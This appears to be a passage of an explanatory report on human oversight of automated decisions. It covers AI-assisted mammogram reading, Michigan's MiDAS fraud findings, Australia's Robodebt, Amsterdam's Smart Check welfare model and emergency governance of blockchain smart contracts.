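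Raising the share of cancers among the cases can also increase false alarms. When the women in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues were originally screened, radiologists caught 61 per cent of the cancers and recalled 2 per cent of the healthy women. In the study, where half the cases were cancers, radiologists working without AI caught 81 per cent but recalled 33 per cent of the healthy women. The study used different radiologists, who could not see earlier mammograms, so the higher share of cancers may not explain the whole change. A 33 per cent false alarm rate would be unacceptable across a whole screening programme, but a higher rate than usual may be tolerable on a short list of high-risk women.

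None of these studies measured how readers' catch rate changes at intermediate levels, such as the 1 in 13 estimated for MASAI. The trial's good overall result suggests that any extra misses in the low-risk group did not outweigh the gains elsewhere, but the second reader and the marks on the images also contributed to those gains.

### Testing readers with planted cases

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant known cases in the normal workload to measure how many cancers their radiologists miss. A programme that uses AI could plant cancers that the software scores low, to measure how often a single radiologist catches the AI's mistakes under working conditions, with cancer as rare as it normally is.

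Planting cases would take some effort. Evans and colleagues had to create a false identity and matching records for each one and keep the results out of the hospital's official reports. They didn't tell a radiologist that a case was planted unless the radiologist tried to file an abnormal finding.

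## Benefit-fraud decisions made without human review in Michigan and Australia

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan ran an unemployment-benefit system that could accuse people of fraud, stop their benefits and fine them without any official looking at the case. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used a partly automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayment of welfare benefits. Both governments later withdrew large numbers of these decisions. Officials had handled some of the wrong decisions themselves, using the same faulty rules as the software.

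### How MiDAS reached a fraud finding

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS ran on logic trees, chains of fixed if-then rules. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which heard a lawsuit by people accused of fraud through the system, described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Staff could step in at almost any stage, but a case could also go from first suspicion to a fraud finding without them.

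MiDAS first compared a person's benefit claim with the wages employers had reported. If the two did not match, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to Midpage (2019), a legal research site, the questionnaire did not explain what had made the claim suspicious. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.

Anyone who missed the deadline received a fraud finding by default. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling, adds that choosing certain answers led to the same finding. The finding ended the person's benefits at once and brought a fourfold penalty, which the state could collect from wages and tax refunds.

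Many people accused of fraud never saw the questions MiDAS was meant to send them. The system searched claims from the previous six years, and according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it sent some questionnaires to dormant online accounts and failed to send others at all. Unlike an approval gate, which blocks an action until a reviewer approves it, the Michigan system let penalties go ahead when the accused did not reply, although an unanswered message is poor evidence that someone meant to cheat.

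People who reported their income honestly could also trigger a mismatch. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The state asked for weekly figures, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer reported what she actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

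### How many findings were wrong

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and later re-examined its fraud findings. The best-known result, that 93 per cent were wrong, covers only the first batch. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases by late 2016 and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency published the final figures in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

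| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly automated, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Wholly automated, final total | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The right comparison for the investigators' 44 per cent is therefore 85 per cent. If the final total includes the whole first batch, the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the remaining automated findings.

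When the agency reversed a fraud finding, it withdrew the accusation of fraud, but the person could still owe money. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Some reversed findings may have been correct, because the agency dropped certain cases when an employer did not supply weekly wage records.

### What the investigators contributed

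The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the fall from 85 to 44 per cent may not be the effect of human review. The investigated cases may have been stronger or more complicated from the start.

The figures also leave out everyone whom an investigator cleared, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. The 44 per cent is the share of investigators' accusations that did not hold up. To calculate what share of the software's mistakes the investigators caught, we would need to know how many of its wrong accusations reached them.

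Suppose, at one extreme, that 85 per cent of the software's accusations were wrong in both groups and that investigators confirmed every real fraud. They would then have had to dismiss about 86 per cent of the wrong accusations to bring the share that were wrong down to 44 per cent. At the other extreme, if only 44 per cent of the accusations sent to investigators were wrong to begin with, they could have produced the same figure by approving every one without reading it.

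It is also uncertain which cases involved staff. In May 2017 the agency described about 28,000 cases as having "some level of staff involvement", but in August it put the total at 22,589. The District Court noted that MiDAS showed human involvement only if a staff member had edited the file, so it would not have shown that an official had read a file without changing it.

### Reviewing a case and reviewing the rule

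The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 fraud determinations that involved staff, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency's reasons for these reversals are more informative than the overall percentage.

In 72 per cent of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned all their money in the first month and then lost their job would appear to have worked while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging.

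An investigator who followed the agency's practice in such a case would have reached the same conclusion as the software. Case review checks the facts and whether the agency applied the rule to them correctly, so it can catch a mistyped wage or a missing document. If the rule itself is wrong, a careful case reviewer may confirm the error, and adding reviewers would confirm it more often. Checking whether the rule is lawful and gives sound results is a separate review.

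Case review could still have helped. In 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained information it had previously lacked. An investigator might have learned some of this by phoning the claimant before making an accusation. It is unclear from the announcement how closely staff had examined the original cases, so some of the averaging errors may also reflect inattention.

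### Few people appealed

People could appeal against a fraud finding, and those who did usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8 per cent of appealed findings were upheld. People with strong evidence were probably more likely to appeal, so this rate may not apply to everyone else. But the agency's own review later reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that nobody had appealed.

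Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 per cent of the total, while the other 62,784 were not appealed. The auditor found that the agency had not given proper notice in 2014, which prevented people from appealing in time. The penalty had already harmed anyone who first learned of a finding from a smaller pay packet or a missing tax refund.

### Officers' checks before Robodebt

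For years before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of a public inquiry's report. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required employers to provide detailed pay records. The department could demand repayment only after this review.

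Under Robodebt, the tax figure became enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department asked people to explain income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

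The Australian government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on reducing staff involvement. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a press release in which the responsible minister praised this as "a jump from 20,000 a year".

The new cases were also weaker on average. Officers had already examined the most suspicious files, and the inquiry thought these had probably yielded most of the money owed. The department was now pursuing nearly 867,000 mismatches from three financial years, and a smaller share of these almost certainly involved large, genuine debts. False alarms were therefore becoming more likely when the department removed the officers' checks.

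### How averaging created a false debt

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only an employer's total for a longer period, often the whole financial year, even if the person had worked for only part of it. Robodebt divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefits. They then lose their job and earn nothing for the other 13 fortnights, report this correctly, and receive $500 in benefits each fortnight. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight.

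The employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

The person owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $5,525. Robodebt could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the demand to $6,077.50. Averaging would have been correct for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight of the year, but people with steady work all year are less likely to need income support.

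Answering the letter did not necessarily help. The website showed the employer's name and the annual total, and some people confirmed the total because it was correct. Nobody had warned them that the department would then average it. Many others did not answer. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

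An officer who obtained payslips in the example above would see that the debt was false. But in a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, staff handled the cases without doing this, and when someone did not respond, they used the employer's total to create a debt. They would have calculated the same $5,525.

### Legal warnings that failed to stop the scheme

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, found that officials had received warnings about averaging before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services designed and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

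The warning reached ministers in a February 2015 briefing, which said the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and consider the necessary changes. By early March, the version for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

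The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing this proposal. Ministers could not properly review a rule that their papers left out.

A second chance came in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began examining the scheme after many newspaper reports of false debts. Social Services gave him a new internal legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled him. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

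The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that Robodebt's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers and officials then cited his report to rebut critics. His review was formally independent, but he relied on the departments for much of his evidence, and Human Services staff contributed heavily to the report. A mistaken review of a rule can do more damage than a mistaken review of a single case, because it falsely assures people that every later decision made under the rule is sound.

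In August 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

### Tribunal decisions the department ignored

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The same reasoning applied to other debts that relied on averaging alone.

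According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, Human Services obeyed the orders in those individual cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. Its own arrangements required it to refer the rulings to Social Services for a possible appeal, but it did not. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn about them.

Two challenges in the Federal Court changed this in 2019. In the first, the department's lawyers warned that averaging had no legal basis. The department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. It also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence of steady fortnightly earnings.

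The government settled the second case in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. The minister had just announced that the department would no longer create debts this way.

### Repayments and settlements

Australia's government announced in 2020 that it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action for A$112 million.

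The Royal Commission later found evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account, and the government agreed to a further settlement in 2025. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved the further settlement in June 2026. Of its $548.5 million total, $475 million goes to about 125,000 claimants, an average of $3,800 each. In September, Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026 to protect these payments. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* explains that the measures exempt the payments from tax and income tests, so they would not reduce recipients' current benefits.

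Michigan's agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. Many other people whose fraud findings it reversed had never paid the penalty, so they were owed no refund. People who also wanted compensation had to establish that they could sue the state, which the Michigan Supreme Court allowed in 2022. According to the University of Michigan (2024), victims received a separate US$20 million settlement after nearly nine years.

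### Australian law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, and departments would explain their systems in plain language and let independent experts examine the underlying rules. The commission also suggested a body with power to audit automated decisions. Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, says the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

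To address the failures over Robodebt, the commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needed a change in the law, with any legal advice attached when it went to Cabinet. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

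Australia still has no general framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026, the government listed developing the framework among its AI safety priorities, as Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

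Existing law sets some limits on automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, says that a computer system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Senate committees also check whether a proposed law would let software make decisions that call for judgement. This authority alone would not have made Robodebt lawful, because allowing a computer to decide does not also allow it to treat average income as actual income. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will also have to include key details about automated decisions, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025).

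Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a broader bill in September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page, lists the bill as not yet passed. The bill would require a risk assessment before an agency automates significant decisions, and would require that officials be able to override high-risk systems. The override would help with a false debt only if the official doubted the averaging rule. The bill's public register and Ombudsman audits would give outsiders a better chance to examine the rule itself.

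Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced a 2018 ruling against Robodebt, doubts that the reforms so far are enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individual rights better and show some promise, though untested, against large-scale harm, but do little about the structural causes.

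## Ethical review of Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was a machine-learning model that scored welfare applications in Amsterdam and selected some for a closer look. It did not grant, refuse or reduce benefits. Every application it flagged went to an official, and another official made the final decision, whereas Michigan's software could make a fraud finding alone. The city began designing the model in 2019, tested it for bias, took outside advice, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

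Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly examined Smart Check. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is their article, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) gives the technical analysis. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on applicants' data, but privacy law allowed it to return only totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, though the overall findings stayed the same.

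### From application to investigation

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted to open fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people from receiving money they would later have to repay. The city forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

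Smart Check took over the first selection. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56, and a member of staff worked through a checklist of six questions for each one, then either cleared it or passed it to an enforcement specialist. The specialist investigated and gave advice, and an income officer decided on the benefit. Applications without a flag went directly to income officers, who could still refer them for investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register.

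Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, a legal article on risk profiling, concludes that the score did not mainly determine what staff did, because the checklist left them room to disagree. This conclusion rests on the written procedure. One checklist question was whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested an irregularity, so staff began with the model's evidence. The share of flags they overruled would better measure their independence. Çapkurt is a vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, which advised on the model.

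### Choosing the inputs

The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes that correlate with ethnicity. It also chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that makes it easier to see which characteristics produced a score.

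A model can treat nationalities differently even when nationality is not one of its inputs. Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that such data contain old biases. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to rate that group as riskier. The city acknowledged that its labels for these cases were open to subjective interpretation.

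More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary work.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on the previous year's applications. Officials rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

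Whether such a model counts as fair depends on how one measures its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

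The second measure suggests the model was unfair to Dutch applicants, since a flag against them was more often wrong, while the other three suggest it was unfair to all other applicants. Amsterdam chose the third, called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second because, in its view, that measure gave too much weight to the model's efficiency and too little to its effect on vulnerable groups.

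A model that wrongly flags the same share of two groups can still put honest applicants in one group at higher risk than those in the other. The figures imply that officials judged 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones to warrant investigation. Suppose the city had adjusted the model to wrongly flag 15 per cent of each group. Of 100 Dutch applicants, 53 would have sound applications and 15 of those would be flagged, a false alarm rate of 28 per cent. Of 100 non-Dutch applicants, only about 40 would have sound applications, so the same 15 wrong flags would mean a false alarm rate of about 37 per cent.

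A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But if the groups differ in how many of their applications warrant investigation, and the model wrongly flags anyone, the third and fourth measures cannot both be equal across groups. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more, and in Amsterdam city officials made that decision.

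### Outside advice and the Participation Council

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The commission is an independent committee with expertise in law, ethics and technology. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Reglement van de Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam 2021* (2021), it can only advise, and officials may depart from its advice if they give reasons. Janssen (2025), in *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam*, dates the commission's advice on the welfare model to May 2023, which was after the pilot had begun, according to the city's own dates.

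The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, opposed the project. It consisted of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 but did not persuade it in two more meetings. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council advised the city to stop the project.

According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council had three objections. It considered treating age as a risk factor discriminatory. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. Finally, it thought that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, noting that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

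At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications the model later scored in the pilot would have been fraudulent. The model flagged 408, so even if it had caught every fraud, nearly nine in ten flagged applications would not have been fraudulent. Those flags were not necessarily wrong, because the model also searched for honest errors, which can leave people in debt too. Bias tests could not determine whether finding those errors justified profiling every applicant.

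The developers removed age and reduced the number of variables, but they continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. The council had taken part in the design, but it had no power to halt the project and stopped engaging with it after six months.

### Reweighting the training data

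The team knew the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct the bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and suspicion, without adding nationality as an input.

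On the test data, the correction nearly eliminated the gap in wrong flags between nationalities. The city had not tried to correct other biases, and men were still more likely than women to receive a wrong flag. The gap between full-time parents and people without children widened. The nationality gap in the share of flags that were wrong, the measure the city had rejected, also widened.

The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers, and internal tests showed a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy. De Koning said the project could continue "because it was fair".

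Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who had been advising the city informally, disagreed. He wrote to officials that balancing the results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Smaller groups would also be harder to test because they would contain fewer cases.

### The live pilot

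The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. A flag could now lead to a real investigation. The application form disclosed the use of the model and let people opt out, though nobody did.

Smart Check flagged 408 of the 1,582 applications, or 26 per cent. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which is plausible because cases worth investigating had been common in the training data. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the model would also have missed more applications that needed checking.

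The direction of the bias had also reversed:

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Nobody has established why this change occurred. Dividing the 408 flags by nationality, sex and outcome leaves small numbers in each group, so chance may explain part of it. The city's own bias analysis was inconclusive about whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked for.

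Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The journalists found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city's final evaluation found that it selected these applications more effectively than the old method and produced fewer false positives.

The pilot's design makes this hard to settle. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced manual selection, which left no direct comparison. Çapkurt describes staff checking applications that the model had already flagged, which fits Lighthouse's account better. Any comparison with caseworkers therefore probably relied on earlier applications. A stronger test would have had caseworkers screen the same 1,582 applications without seeing the scores.

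### Who stopped Smart Check

The city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The council held a technical session on the evaluation in March 2024 and agreed to the alderman's decision in April.

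The stated reason for ending the project was the bias analysis. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and Groot Wassink concluded that he could not rule this out with certainty. He later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias. De Zwart had formally recommended ending the project earlier in November, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. His advice may have contributed, but the Participation Council had made a similar case 20 months earlier and the project had continued, whereas in November the city also had the pilot's results.

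Çapkurt criticises the alderman's standard because nobody can exclude bias with certainty. In Çapkurt's view, the city should have decided how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce it. Setting a limit before the pilot would also have made it clearer whether to stop or collect more data after an inconclusive result.

### Whether the review worked

The review can be read as a success. The city tested the model on past applications, limited its first live use, checked the results and stopped before the harm could spread. Amsterdam's alderman ended Smart Check within months of the pilot, although his staff had spent years on it and wanted to continue. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for years after its first legal warning. Amsterdam's tests also revealed bias among caseworkers that the city might not otherwise have measured.

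The opposing view is that the review came too late. The Participation Council had said before any test that the city should not profile applicants this way. The city went ahead and spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and real applicants risked being wrongly flagged. IJmker heard a colleague suggest that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents personally. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as when profiling is justified.

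The events support each reading in part. The review stopped a model that failed a bias test, but it did not require elected politicians to answer the council's objection before development continued. If the pilot had shown equal rates of wrong flags, the city would probably have continued, even though the objection about proportionality would have been just as strong. But if the city had stopped in March 2022, it would have rejected the model before anyone knew how it compared with caseworkers.

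Ending the pilot also returned the selection to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was itself a decision to accept a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a Participation Council member, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare decisions.

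The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). Until a replacement was ready, the city planned to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients, without a local law setting out their role.

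## Votes, delays and emergency councils in blockchain contracts

Amsterdam's alderman had the authority to end Smart Check, but nobody has that authority over a smart contract in its simplest form. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many separate computers copy and update together. People send digital money to it, and it pays the money out when set conditions are met. For example, a contract might hold a buyer's payment and release it to the seller once a delivery company records that the parcel has arrived.

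A smart contract holds money and enforces the limits on its use, whereas signed payment mandates depend on shops and payment companies to enforce their limits. Every computer on the blockchain network runs the contract's code and checks the result, so no single operator can halt a payment or make one that the code does not allow. Smart contracts are the clearest example of an automated trust architecture designed to need no human decision. But they run their code even when it is faulty, and after some expensive mistakes developers began adding ways for people to intervene.

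### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). In 2016 it raised ether worth about $150 million, and its investors were supposed to vote on which projects to back. That June, someone exploited a flaw in the code to move about a third of the ether into a separate account. The DAO's own rules prevented that ether from leaving the account for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to argue about what to do.

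In July, Ethereum's developers released software that rewrote the ledger so investors could withdraw their money. Supporters thought investors should not lose their savings to a programming error. Opponents replied that if people could reverse a transaction they disliked, the ledger was no more neutral than a bank. Most of the network adopted the change, but a minority kept the original ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

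### Tools for changing a contract

Rewriting a ledger requires agreement across a whole network, which makes it a poor way to fix everyday mistakes. Many later contracts include their own machinery for policy governance:

- In a token vote, people who hold a project's governance token vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. Many holders delegate their votes to someone else.
- A timelock is a compulsory delay between the approval of a change and the moment it takes effect. Users can read the new code in the meantime, and withdraw their money if they object.
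- A multi-signature wallet acts only when a set number of people sign, such as nine out of twelve. It is an approval gate with several reviewers.
- A pause function lets a chosen person or group stop certain operations.
- An emergency council is a small group that can act without a vote or a delay, usually through a multi-signature wallet.

A long timelock protects users from a harmful change, but if a harmful change gets through anyway, the same timelock holds up its repair.

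### Compound's nine-day wait

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum that pays its users rewards in a token called COMP. Its developer, Compound Labs, had handed control of the rules to COMP holders. An update they had approved, Proposal 62, took effect on 29 September 2021. It was supposed to change how lenders and borrowers shared the rewards, but a bug let some users claim far too much COMP. The money that users had deposited or borrowed was safe. The Block reported the bug within hours in *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021).

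Nobody could switch off the rewards without a vote. BeInCrypto's *compound finance passes proposal to fix comp distribution bug* lists two days of review, three days of voting and two days in the timelock. According to the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks, the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

Proposal 63 would have suspended all rewards while developers worked on a repair. BeInCrypto reported that it passed, but Compound's newsletter, *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters*, lists it as cancelled on 6 October, so it never took effect. The repair, Proposal 64, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update.

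Users continued to drain tokens during the wait. NewsBTC's *compound finance suffers bug* reported that about 280,000 COMP was at risk. According to ForkLog, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, later raised the figure to 490,000 COMP, worth about $161.7 million. The final loss was smaller because some people returned tokens. Leshner had asked for them on Twitter, offering 10% as a reward and warning that the payments would otherwise be reported to the US tax authority as income.

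COMP holders approved the repair by 1,037,107 votes to 0, so the delay did not resolve any dispute about whether to fix the bug. Tally, which publishes a newsletter on this kind of voting, saw a case for shorter delays because a few large holders still dominated many projects, which in theory made it harder for an outsider to force through a malicious change.

Shorter delays would also leave less time to check a repair. COMP holders had the full process in which to find the original bug but missed it, like the programmers who missed silent defects in finished code. The repair also had to work with other companies' software, which relied on reward claims not failing. It still left users of six affected markets unable to collect their rewards until a later update.

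Leshner did not think decentralisation was to blame. A pause function covering only the rewards would probably have prevented much of the loss if someone had used it promptly. It would not have given anyone power over deposits, and COMP holders could still have taken a week to examine the repair.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

The Arbitrum One network processes transactions separately and then settles them on Ethereum. Holders of its ARB token vote on its rules as a body called the ArbitrumDAO. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires a change to the core software to receive more votes for than against, with a minimum turnout of 150 million to 450 million tokens, depending on how many tokens holders have delegated. Voting takes at least 14 days. Several waiting periods follow to give objectors time to withdraw their money, and the whole process normally lasts at least 42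 days.

In a security emergency, the Security Council can skip all of this. Any nine of its 12 members can change the software immediately. The council must later publish a report explaining what it did and why it was justified. Nine members can also approve routine maintenance without a token vote, but those changes still go through the waiting periods. The threshold for routine changes used to be seven, according to the auditing firm ChainSecurity.

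ARB holders elect the council six members at a time. Members elected from March 2026 onwards serve two-year terms, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*. No more than three members should come from one organisation, and it takes four to block an action. ARB holders can remove a member early if at least 10 per cent of eligible tokens are used to vote and five-sixths of the votes favour removal. They can also vote to reduce the council's powers or abolish it.

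The council has used its emergency power at least four times since October 2025:

| Date (US Eastern time) | Reason | Time taken | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Software flaw | About 2 hours after notice | Upgraded the software |
| 20 April 2026 | Theft from KelpDAO | About 2 days after the theft | Froze 30,766 ETH |
| 24 May 2026 | Flaw in the voting system | About 66 hours after notice | Blocked the flaw's use |
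| 29 October 2026 | Theft from Binance | Same day as the theft | Froze 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB |

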